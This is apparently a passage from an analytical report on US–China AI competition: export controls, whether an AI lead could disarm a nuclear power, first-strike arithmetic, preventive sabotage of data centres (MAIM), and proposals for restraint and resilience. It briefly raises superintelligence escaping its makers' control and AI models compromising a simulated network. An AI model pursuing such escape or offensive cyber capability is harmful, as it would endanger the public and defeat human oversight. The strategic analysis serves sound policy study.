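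The US export controls are hard to explain by commercial interest because they hurt the country's most valuable chip company. Ordinary military caution could explain some of them, since a government may want to deny a rival better weapons even if it doesn't expect AI gains to compound. But Sullivan's demand for the largest possible lead went beyond such caution, and the October 2022 controls put that demand into practice. The belief in compounding gains seems to have shaped American chip policy, but not strongly or steadily enough to override the wish to sell chips.

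### The argument over seeking a lead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind the case for racing: AGI is feasible soon, controlling it would give a decisive strategic advantage, a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and some other state is racing or will race. A decisive strategic advantage is superiority great enough for a state to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. They doubt the second and fourth assumptions, but their main objection applies even if all four are true. Racing leaves less time to learn how to control AI, and a state gains nothing by being first to build a system that nobody can control. Racing also discourages cooperation on safety and gives rivals a motive for preventive war.

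Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion from the same danger in 2024. He argued that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of that lead to work on safety at the critical moment, while one with a rival close behind could not. The leading country could also negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Others who favour speed add that safety researchers need to study advanced models and may need to use them in their work, so slowing AI down would slow safety research too. They also point out that delay would postpone medical and economic benefits.

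The RAND model gives Aschenbrenner's argument some support. If a careful state won 40% of the time against an accelerating rival, instead of 20%, the rival's payoff from accelerating alone would be 40, less than the 50 it gets from mutual caution. A large lead could have this effect because caution would reduce the leader's chance of winning by less. Export controls are a better way to get such a lead than hurrying, because they slow the follower without requiring the leader to neglect safety.

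But the leader has to be willing to use the time. Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned, meaning that it would do what its makers intend. They also think Aschenbrenner assumed too easily that China would accept American terms or that the United States could force it to. China's leaders cannot know whether the United States would use a large lead to be careful or to dominate them, and an American promise would be hard to enforce once the lead had grown. China therefore has more reason to hurry as the American lead grows, even though a larger lead would let the United States be more careful.

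## Whether an AI lead could overcome a secure nuclear arsenal

China's nuclear weapons partly determine how much it has to fear from a large American lead in AI. The Soviet Union fell far behind in the 1980s but did not have to fear invasion, because it could retaliate even after a nuclear first strike. A lead in AI would remove this protection only if the leader could destroy nearly all of its rival's warheads, stop the rest in flight, or prevent the rival from launching them.

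### Why nuclear weapons make other resources less cumulative

Before 1945, a state usually had to defeat its enemy's army before it could inflict mass harm on the enemy's civilians. Thomas Schelling pointed out that nuclear weapons removed this step. Fearon applies Schelling's point to North Korea in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* (2025), a chapter in a RAND volume. North Korea's population is 7% the size of the United States' and 2% the size of China's, and the country would once have needed a great power to protect it from either. Now it can deter an invasion by itself. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they do not make an invasion any safer as long as some North Korean weapons would survive an attack.

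Van Evera argues that resources become less cumulative once two states can destroy each other's main cities. Further weapons are then of little use to either state, and so are the factories, oil fields and territory needed to make them. Gaining or losing such resources therefore has little effect on a state's security. Bases and buffer zones also lose much of their value, because missiles can cross oceans.

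Disputes then depend more on resolve. Schelling and Robert Jervis argued that the side that cares more about the outcome, and will run a higher risk of nuclear war, tends to win. Fearon compares conflict before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which states bid by taking risks. Defenders usually have the advantage in such a crisis, because a state values its own survival more than others value conquering it.

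This reasoning assumes that leaders care whether their cities survive. Van Evera names Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot as leaders who cared little about their own people's suffering, and he thinks material resources would become more cumulative again among states ruled by such people. Nuclear weapons protect only states that have them or have an ally willing to use them. A state that leads in industry or AI could still use its advantage to take territory from the rest.

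### Three routes to disarming a nuclear power

Leopold Aschenbrenner claimed in 2024 that a lead of a few months in AI could bring a military advantage that would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025)). *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes a similar argument. Patell and Guest cite both works for the claim that AI could yield a decisive strategic advantage. They add that the leader would first have to make the expected harm from retaliation bearable, which is technically very demanding.

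Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani examined whether an AI lead could overcome a secure nuclear arsenal in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, and at greater length in a 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. They consider three routes: destroying the arsenal in a first strike, shooting down the missiles, and disabling the systems leaders use to order a launch.

Submarines are the hardest targets for a first strike. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, sound travels through it in complicated ways, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. An AI system might combine faint clues that people would miss, such as sounds, small disturbances in the magnetic field, and wakes detectable by radar satellites. It could also search satellite images for the lorries that carry Russian and Chinese missiles. Even an approximate location would help, because the attacker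 could bombard the whole area with nuclear warheads.

Pruet and colleagues apply their example of tenfold faster research on undersea sensors to the twelve Columbia-class submarines that the United States plans to build. Before the last one first went on patrol, the science would be fifty years beyond the level now expected at the end of its service life. The US Navy could not easily keep up, because the first submarine, begun in 2020, should not be finished until 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), and the class is supposed to serve until late in the century. But the example concerns only scientific knowledge, and a rival navy would still have to build the sensors and spread them across the oceans. Similar research could also make submarines quieter or show how to fool the sensors.

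Missile defence is currently weak. A missile from Russia or China would reach the United States in about half an hour, travelling through space at around 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy says the United States might spend $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. AI could help distinguish warheads from decoys and design lighter interceptors. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

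Command systems are the hardest to assess because governments keep their weaknesses secret. The American command network has more than 150 components, including satellites, radars and command posts. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that autonomous weapons such as small drones could attack such targets very quickly, and hackers might interrupt warnings or orders. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to findings about new weaknesses in cryptography, and the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run.

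Nuclear command networks very probably contain undiscovered flaws too. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) suggests that attackers could use such flaws to confuse or delay a rival's early-warning systems, but probably not to take them over. The institute's simulated network had no active defenders, whereas a real attacker would face some of the best-protected systems in the world, many cut off from outside networks, and could not rehearse on them without risking discovery. New mathematics would not break every code. Fearon suggests using printed tables of random codes. If sender and receiver keep these codes secret and use each only once, no amount of computing can break them.

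Interrupting communications would also just delay retaliation, unless the attacker destroyed the weapons in the meantime. British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

### How rarely a strike could afford to miss

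Suppose a rival has 300 warheads, each in a separate place, and the attacker has the same small chance *q* of missing each one. If the misses are independent, the chance that no warhead survives is (1 − *q*)^300. A formula from Tan gives the value that the prize must have to justify the attempt. If a strike succeeds with probability *π*, the prize must be worth more than

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*

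where *I* is the cost of the attack and *D* the damage from retaliation. The last column of the table sets *I* at 10 and *D* at 1,000.

| Chance of missing each warhead | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives | Prize needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | almost zero | beyond any realistic value |
| 1% | 3 | 5% | 19,600 |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 74% | 364 |
| 0.01% | 0.03 | 97% | 41 |

An attacker that is 99% reliable against each warhead would almost certainly suffer retaliation. For a 90% chance of complete success, its miss rate could be no higher than about one warhead in 2,850.

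Missile defences could intercept warheads that the strike missed, so neither system would have to be close to perfect. If the strike missed 2% of the warheads and the defences let through 5% of those, 0.1% of the original arsenal would get through.

The attacker's chance of success also depends on how the rival spreads its warheads. One submarine can carry as many as 200, which survive or are destroyed together. If the 300 warheads were split evenly among three submarines, and the attacker had a 1% chance of missing each submarine, it would have a 97% chance of destroying them all, but missing even one would leave at least 100 warheads. A state therefore gains more from adding hiding places than from adding warheads to existing ones.

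The misses might not be independent. If a single new decoy fooled the software the whole attack relied on, dozens of weapons would survive at once.

Tan notes that the prize needed to justify a first strike rises with the damage from retaliation, so more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive. He thinks the race to AGI lacks this safeguard because he assumes the winner would dominate the loser completely and leave it no means of retaliating. If the loser has nuclear weapons, he is assuming an answer to the question in dispute, which is whether an AI lead could prevent it from retaliating.

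The table also treats all retaliation as equally disastrous. Winter-Levy says that most academic specialists reason this way, but that American governments have long pursued what strategists call damage limitation, because they consider losing two cities much better than losing twenty. By that standard, an AI system that cut the number of surviving warheads from 300 to five would matter a great deal, even if nobody could promise to destroy them all.

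### Why hiding is easier than finding

Fearon thinks that even AI far more capable than people would be unlikely to make a disarming strike reliable, because some of the information it needed would not exist yet. If a general chooses between two plans of attack by tossing a coin in private, no AI, however intelligent, could predict the choice before the order goes out. Submarine commanders could choose their routes the same way.

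A strike would also involve thousands of steps, from sensors to missiles to the people operating them, and nearly all of them would have to work on the first attempt. Operators of other complex systems, such as air traffic control, can correct them after every failure, but nobody can test a nuclear first strike. An AI system might simulate one and report a 99% chance of success, but the simulation would rest on many assumptions, and its users could not tell whether the figure was accurate. An attacker would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a miss to be 95% confident that the chance of missing a warhead was below 0.1%.

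This argument is weaker for finding weapons than for destroying them, because finding them can be tested in peacetime. A navy could follow enemy submarines for years, check its tracking records whenever one returned to port, and might become justifiably confident that it knew where they all were. But it could not test whether it could sink them all within a few minutes while also destroying every silo and mobile launcher.

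The rival would take countermeasures, many of which do not require advanced AI. It could hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers, or play recordings of submarine noise underwater. If submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, Russia could move its missile submarines into Lake Baikal and China could use Lake Qinghai, where hostile navies cannot follow. A state could counter better missile defences with manoeuvrable hypersonic missiles or with decoys, which are often much cheaper than interceptors.

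States can also deliver nuclear warheads without missiles. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo. A state could also release underwater drones near a port or hide small nuclear devices in an enemy country in advance. Fearon asks why a government that cannot keep out drugs should expect to keep out bombs, and notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. A perfect missile shield would encourage rivals to try such methods.

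Fearon reports that Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that no computer could solve the sensor problem well enough for a perfect first strike. The computer would have to work out which signals from different sensors come from the same object. If three sensors each detect ten objects, there are about 13 trillion ways to match up their reports, and every extra object or decoy multiplies the possibilities. No known method always finds the best match quickly.

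Winter-Levy doubts he would go as far as Geist. A problem that is intractable in the worst case can still have good approximate solutions in most real cases, as delivery companies find when they plan routes. But an approximation that loses track of one submarine is not enough for a first strike, and the rival can deliberately create hard cases with decoys. Geist's argument probably does not rule out a disarming strike, but it helps explain why more computing power may add less certainty than one would expect.

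Successful countermeasures can also make the world more dangerous. Lorries that drive faster to avoid detection have more accidents, and governments that fear losing their communications may let junior officers order a launch. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States, China and Russia are already seeking to upgrade their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in deterrence.

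### If the leader can build faster than its rival can adapt

Pimpale gives the best reply to Fearon. He accepts that a first strike has been impractical, but argues that the main obstacle is cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, missile defence isn't worth building. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while a less advanced rival still paid $1 million per missile, it would be. The country leading in AI could also afford radar satellites, underwater drones and more accurate missiles at the same time.

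However, his example requires interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper, and he forecasts that military hardware will become only about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. An interceptor would then cost as much as the missile, and the rival could regain the advantage by adding cheap decoys.

Even a tenfold cost reduction would require large savings in manufacturing and parts. At two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale cites, research and development took 28–48% of spending, and sales and administration took 21–22%. If AI did all this work for free, total costs would fall by only about half to two-thirds. Pimpale points out that many parts are expensive because of the skilled work behind them. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to tell which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 although its materials may cost a few thousand. His forecast is therefore possible, but only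 if AI transforms the suppliers as well as the companies that design the weapons.

His argument applies better to expensive countermeasures, such as new submarines and silos, than to cheap ones, such as netting and dummy lorries. It also depends on timing. Winter-Levy sees the critical question as whether AI gives the leader new military capabilities faster than its rivals can adapt. During parts of the Cold War, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines well because the Soviet navy was slow to make them quieter, though never well enough for a disarming strike. If AI sped up the leader's research as much as some growth models suggest, similar gaps could open more quickly.

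A rival would notice thousands of new satellites or interceptors and have years to respond. It might not notice that the leader had become much better at analysing data the leader already collected, which could expose the rival's mobile launchers. This is the most worrying possibility for a state that relies on reacting to threats, although that state could take cheap precautions before it had proof that it needed them.

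A state with an AI lead would still have to believe that it had the advantage. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon. But leaders may be less sceptical than she expects. Van Evera quotes American and Soviet officers and officials who insisted in the 1970s and early 1980s that a nuclear war was winnable, even though each country could have absorbed an attack and still destroyed the other several times over.

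Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They suggest that people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason not to rule anything out. Fearon admits that he would have no answer to an AI that could control the minds of generals or presidents, but he argues that nobody can plan sensibly if AI may do anything the laws of physics allow. Racing to build such a system would make no sense either, because people could not trust even their own government with it.

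Pimpale and Winter-Levy agree that a large, sudden lead would be more dangerous than a small or gradual one. If countries had similar tools, a lag of several months would give the follower time to hide more weapons. The follower might not have enough time if the leader made several years' worth of progress in those months.

### What a lead could still buy

An article in Lawfare concludes that the winner of the race to AGI would not rule the world if nuclear arsenals survive. The winner could still gain a great deal in disputes where its rival's survival is not at stake.

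Economic pressure has clear limits. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, yet they have been unable to make it give up its nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy calls the record of sanctions and cyber operations against nuclear-armed states extremely mixed. Pressure is more likely to work on issues such as tariffs or market access, where giving in would not threaten the government's survival. A richer state can also sustain an arms race for longer, as the United States did against the Soviet Union.

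The leader could probably gain more by winning over other countries. It could offer them chips, models, investment and protection, and in return they might provide bases, markets and parts of the supply chain. Van Evera notes that a nuclear power can protect an ally by stationing tripwire troops there, so an invader would have to fight the nuclear power too. American troops in West Germany did this during the Cold War. An AI lead could be cumulative in the competition for allies even if it did nothing to disarm China or Russia, because each new ally would help the leader attract or protect the next.

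Better conventional forces would also matter in third countries and on disputed borders. Fearon gives the example of Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He thinks that if China were first to use AI to improve its targeting, it might disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Once both sides have such systems, he expects them to favour defenders, because attackers must cross open ground or water where they are exposed to sensors and missiles. So an early lead would be useful mainly for a short time, and only if the state could quickly produce the weapons and train its forces to use them.

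An AI lead could also make nuclear threats more credible, even if a disarming strike remained impossible. Suppose two states quarrel over a third country that is worth 20 to the leader and 40 to its rival, and a nuclear war would cost each of them 1,000. A state that values the prize at *V* and would lose *D* in a war gains by standing firm as long as the risk of war is below

*V*/(*V* + *D*)

The leader would accept a risk of war of about 2% and the rival about 4%, so the rival should prevail. If better targeting and missile defences reduced the leader's losses to 400, it would accept a risk of almost 5%, and the rival would have reason to back down.

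Damage limitation would thus restore part of the connection between resources and power that nuclear weapons had weakened. The rival could regain its old position by paying for more warheads and hiding places. If AI had made the leader's weapons much cheaper, the rival might have to keep outspending the leader just to stay equally secure.

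## Whether a state would attack to stop a rival's AI lead

A state that fears a rival's AI lead could build more warheads, try to catch up, or attack the rival's AI programme before the lead becomes dangerous. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the ability to attack could restrain the leader. They describe an arrangement called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so it has little reason to try. They modelled the idea on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war without being destroyed in return.

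### How mutual sabotage would work

The proposal assumes that superintelligence would either let one state dominate the others or escape its makers' control, so rivals could not tolerate a project to build it, whether the project succeeded or failed. It also assumes that rivals would notice the project in time and that damaging it would be much easier than protecting it. Training a frontier model takes enormous data centres, which depend on power, cooling and staff whom foreign spies might recruit.

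A worried state would start with espionage. If it found a threatening project, it could use hackers or insiders to quietly spoil the training. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks on power supplies or cooling systems, then to physical attacks on the data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the milder steps to be enough in most cases. They say they are describing how states are likely to behave, not advocating attacks. To keep the arrangement stable, they want states to explain in advance what they would respond to and how, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that ordinary AI work does not look like a bid for dominance.

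As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor China appears to have adopted a doctrine of attacking to stop a rival's AI lead, or to have publicly threatened to attack the other's AI projects. American export controls slow China down without damaging anything it already has. Data centres have become military targets for other reasons. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, but it was already in conflict with the United States and was not trying to stop an American AI project.

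### When leaders might attack

The most systematic study of the danger comes from RAND. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, worked out which conditions make a preventive attack more likely and applied them to AGI. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes their four variables, which work roughly as follows:

| Variable | More pressure to attack | Less pressure to attack |
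|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | large, rapid and lasting | slow enough for others to catch up |
| Effectiveness of an attack | AGI depends on a few vulnerable sites | data centres are dispersed, hardened and duplicated |
| Cost of an attack | fighting would probably stay limited | general war is likely |
| Expected conflict with the rival | the rival will attack or make extreme demands once stronger | the rival will probably leave others alone |

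A state would face strong pressure to attack over AGI only if its leaders believed that AGI would bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that force could stop a rival from gaining them without leading to a general war as bad as the outcome they fear. The pressure would be greater still if they also expected rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. These conditions are unlikely to all hold at once, and after examining three scenarios Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low.

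*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* finds, as did an earlier version of the study, that an attack is somewhat more likely when a state already has AGI and wants to keep its monopoly than when a state wants to stop a rival from getting one. One likely reason is that a state with AGI would know what the technology can do, whereas a state without it would have to act on a forecast. The state with AGI might also have better means of attack. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its atomic monopoly, but for most of that time it could not have won quickly.

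### Gradual and abrupt gains

Pruet and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, reach a similar view of the trailing state by comparing two extreme cases. They imagine one country that leads in AI and another that is permanently behind. The leader can race ahead or agree to preserve rough parity, and the follower can attack the leader's AI or wait.

If AI improves gradually as countries put more resources into it, the country that is behind has little reason to attack the leader, because war would hurt it and it could tolerate the result of waiting. If a small increase in resources brings an abrupt jump in capability, waiting could harm that country more than a war would. The leader wants to preserve its lead in both cases, because AI is valuable even to a country that faces no military threat. An agreement on parity would therefore be most useful when capability jumps abruptly, but that is also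 when the leader would have the most to give up.

Gains in military planning, for example, could be abrupt. If a plan looks attractive for six moves but leads to disaster on the seventh, a planner that can reliably look only six moves ahead will fall into the trap. One that can look seven ahead will avoid it and can set the same trap for others. A slight improvement in planning then makes a large difference, although most operations probably have no single turning point like this.

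Pruet and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, in which AI becomes extraordinarily good at a few things, such as hacking, but remains ordinary at others. A follower might then fear for its communications without expecting to lose its economy or its army.

Change since 2023 has looked more gradual, with Chinese models usually reaching American levels within months. A state that close behind might not want to attack. Karl Mueller of RAND, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), suggests that China might let the Americans develop AGI first, copy what it could, and expect to make better use of the technology. Sabotage would then destroy research China hoped to copy, so spying would be more useful.

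### How much risk an attack could justify

In Powell's model of preventive war, fighting settles the dispute forever, but an attack on a rival's AI programme would probably only delay the programme. The value of a delay depends on what the attacker would lose once its rival finished.

Suppose a state's present position is worth 100, and it will permanently lose *L* of this when its rival completes an AI project. The rival is about to finish, an attack would delay it by *T* years, and the state values each year at 90% of the one before. The attack might also set off a war that leaves the state with nothing. Attacking is then better than waiting if the risk of such a war is below

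1 − (100 − *L*)/(100 − 0.9^*T* × *L*)

The table shows the highest risk of war that the state would accept:

| Loss if the rival finishes | One-year delay | Two-year delay | Five-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| 40 | 6% | 11% | 21% |
| 90 | 47% | 63% | 79% |

The size of the loss a state expects affects its decision to attack more than the length of the delay an attack would cause. A state that expects to lose almost everything would accept more risk to delay its rival by one year than a state expecting a loss of 40 would accept to delay it by five. A state facing an ordinary disadvantage therefore has good reason not to attack if the damage would be short-lived, but that reason is weak for a government that thinks its survival is at stake.

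There are good reasons to expect a smaller loss. Nuclear arsenals would probably survive a rival's lead in AI. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* also argues that being first with AGI would bring less advantage in war than people tend to assume. Opponents adapt, and great powers would still face obstacles to winning decisively. The change might also come slowly. Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and thinks economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to integrate it widely.

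The delay an attack would cause depends on the target. American AI development is spread across several companies and many sites, so stopping it would take a large attack that nobody could mistake for an accident. China has far fewer chips, so losing a few major data centres would probably set it back further. China, as the trailing state, therefore has the harder target, even though it has more reason to fear being left behind. In either country, an attack on buildings would leave many of the researchers alive, and copies of their models might survive elsewhere.

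The threat of retaliation is the strongest restraint. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think leaders might do so again if they could see that a rival's AI was improving itself explosively. The dispute over Taiwan and its chip factories would make such a crisis more dangerous.

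Smaller attacks carry less risk. A government might hack a laboratory or bribe an employee and hope that nobody could prove who did it. Mueller points out that threats of retaliation do little to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden, though attacks small enough to conceal may also achieve less. A discovered attack could still start a larger conflict.

### Belief and fact

No government would know in advance how much it would lose, so its decision would depend on what it believed. In the example above, a state certain of losing 90 would accept a 47% risk of war for a one-year delay. If it saw an even chance of losing 90 or losing nothing, it would accept about 8%. If it put the chance of losing 90 at one in ten, it would accept only 1%. Doubt about whether AI can be decisive therefore greatly reduces the risk of war a state would accept, even if the technology stays the same.

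Mueller thinks leaders' expectations matter more for peace than how close anyone is to AGI. A government could attack because it wrongly believed that its rival was about to disarm it, or do nothing because it mistook a real danger for science fiction. Rendall and colleagues think that, for now, governments are more likely to dismiss the danger. This lowers the risk of war, but it also makes governments less careful about losing control of AI.

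*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates a roughly 70% chance that China would notice a large American lead and expect it to leave China powerless. The estimate is one analyst's judgement, and it depends on Chinese leaders becoming much better informed about AI over the next few years.

Clark sees a dilemma for government advisers, who want leaders to take powerful AI seriously even though a leader who does so is more likely to consider an attack. Mueller advises a government that is ahead in AI to avoid exaggerating what AGI could do. The American government cannot easily control the message, because AI companies attract investors by promising enormous changes.

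### Objections to threats of sabotage

Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, makes three main objections to MAIM in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He doubts that the threat is credible, that states would have good enough intelligence about one another's projects, and that there is a clear threshold at which they should act.

Gathering intelligence on a rival's AI is a serious problem because AI is harder to count than missiles. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not whether its chips are answering customers' questions or designing a better model. Pruet and colleagues raise the possibility that major scientific discoveries could happen inside a data centre with almost nothing for outsiders to observe. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the RAND volume, thinks the long uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival, because states may misjudge one another's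 progress. Inspections could help, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, but the inspected state would have to reveal a great deal about its most valuable technology to the country most likely to sabotage it.

Even with complete access, an observer might not be able to tell whether a state had crossed a red line. METR had confidential data from inside Anthropic and still could not say with confidence whether the company had met its own threshold by the summer. A foreign intelligence service would usually know much less, and it would also have to judge whether faster research was a bid for dominance or ordinary commercial competition.

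Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make their red lines clear beforehand, which would reduce the risk that a rival crosses one by accident. But Mueller notes that a rival can also use a precise line to judge how far it can safely go. Leaders dislike committing to a particular response, and American and Russian leaders have repeatedly failed to carry out such threats in the past decade.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider deterrence a promising way to prevent a race, but expect it to slow AI down rather than stop it permanently. Delay might be enough for MAIM to work, since a state might give up a bid for dominance if it expected sabotage every time it tried again. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry about laboratories getting better at keeping out hackers and spies. This is a harder problem for MAIM, because if only missiles could still stop a project, a worried state would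 have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war.

The threat may also be less mutual than its name suggests. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) examined the proposal soon after it appeared. Drawing on that commentary, Mueller later compared the problem to chess, in which a losing player may gladly give up a rook to take the opponent's queen. If sabotage and retaliation destroyed both countries' most advanced AI, the leader would lose more. The leader's threat to respond in kind would then do little to deter the follower, and a threat of heavier punishment would be harder to believe.

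Preparing for sabotage could itself make war more likely. To be ready to disable a rival's data centres, a state would have to penetrate the networks and power systems that supply them, and the rival might mistake this for the start of a general attack. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states already have the means and the motive, so agreeing on the steps beforehand is safer than improvising them in a crisis. This is a reasonable argument for discussing the danger, but it does not show that the threats will work. Covert sabotage is the most believable step in the sequence, but it is hard to use as a warning because a state's methods are only useful if they stay secret.

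### Promising restraint

Other states might rely on assurances from the leader instead of threatening it. Patell and Guest explore how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They see this as a way to protect the United States, which would suffer severe harm in a preventive war even if it won.

The promise has to remain believable after the balance of power has changed, which is difficult to ensure. A government might agree to pay a financial penalty if it breaks the promise, but a sum painful today could be trivial to a country AI has made ten times richer. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if they gained from the breach. The government making the promise may also lose the next election, or become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. Patell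 and Guest therefore also consider measures that would make an attack difficult or impossible, whoever was in office. They suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern AI models' behaviour, and using hardware to prevent models from having certain capabilities. The strongest such measures depend on technology that does not yet exist.

Partial reassurance could still help if rivals are uncertain. Suppose China sees a 50% chance that AI will make a decisive advantage possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then get one, and a 50% chance that the Americans would use it to destroy Chinese independence. The overall chance of China losing its independence this way is 12.5%. If American assurances lowered the last figure to 20%, the overall chance would fall to 5%. With a loss of 90 and a one-year delay, the risk of war that China would accept would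 fall from about 1.3% to 0.5%.

The assurances also only need to last until China catches up, which may be just a few years if China expects to do so that soon. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja are more pessimistic, writing in 2025 that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them." This is a strong objection to relying on promises alone, but rivals can decide that a war is the greater danger without trusting each other completely.

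### Making an attack less useful

In 2026, RAND published AGI Rideout, a proposal by Frelinger and Mueller for getting the United States through the development of AGI without a strategic disaster, whoever wins the race. The proposal does not try to slow AI down. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disable, for instance with spare capacity and better protection, and prepare defences against military uses of AI that might develop quickly elsewhere.

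In the earlier table, a state facing a loss of 40 would accept a 21% risk of war to delay its rival by five years. If backup sites cut the delay to one year, it would accept only 6%. The effect is proportionally smaller for a desperate state, whose accepted risk would fall from 79% to 47%. Resilience also costs money from the start, and companies may resist paying for protection or duplicate sites that slow their own progress.

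Rideout conflicts with MAIM, which depends on each side's projects remaining vulnerable. If a state protected its data centres well, its rival might not be able to tell whether it was preparing to survive an attack or to race ahead without interference. Mueller acknowledges that a state cannot both protect itself as much as possible and reassure others by staying exposed. He still favours many kinds of resilience because spare data centres threaten a rival less than missiles or offensive hacking tools do.

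Mazarr proposes that the great powers practice mutual restraint, try to convince one another that they are not seeking domination, and make sure that a single act of sabotage could not cripple them. This approach would not rely on threats of war to control AI, but it needs some cooperation from governments that now see each other as rivals. Mueller recommends starting with talks on shared risks and on uses of AI that benefit both countries, though he expects these to help only modestly at first.

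### An agreement not to build superintelligence

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for racing to superintelligence is self-defeating. That case assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. But rivals who understood it would have good reason to attack before the project was finished, perhaps by hacking or with conventional weapons, in the hope of keeping the war limited.

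A state could race without much risk of attack only if its rivals did not grasp the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought they might win themselves. The first possibility contradicts the case for racing, and a project large enough to produce superintelligence would be hard to hide. The third offers some safety only because the outcome is in doubt. Katzke and Futerman therefore recommend a verified agreement not to build superintelligence. They think each state would prefer mutual restraint to a race and would race only if it expected others to, so the main problem is trust.

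They believe inspectors could solve this problem because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI and would not be part of the ordinary economy. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue instead that military and civilian AI are almost indistinguishable, so inspectors would have to examine closely guarded commercial and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a group that requires military AI to use distinctive hardware or safety procedures, making it easier to recognise.

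The AI industry of late 2026 looks more like the one Vaynman and Volpe describe. The companies closest to superintelligence train models for paying customers and use the same models to improve the next ones, so nobody can easily separate the dangerous project from the business. Governments could more easily check a limit on the size of data centres or training runs than a ban on certain research, but they would have to tighten the limit as better methods reduced the computation needed.
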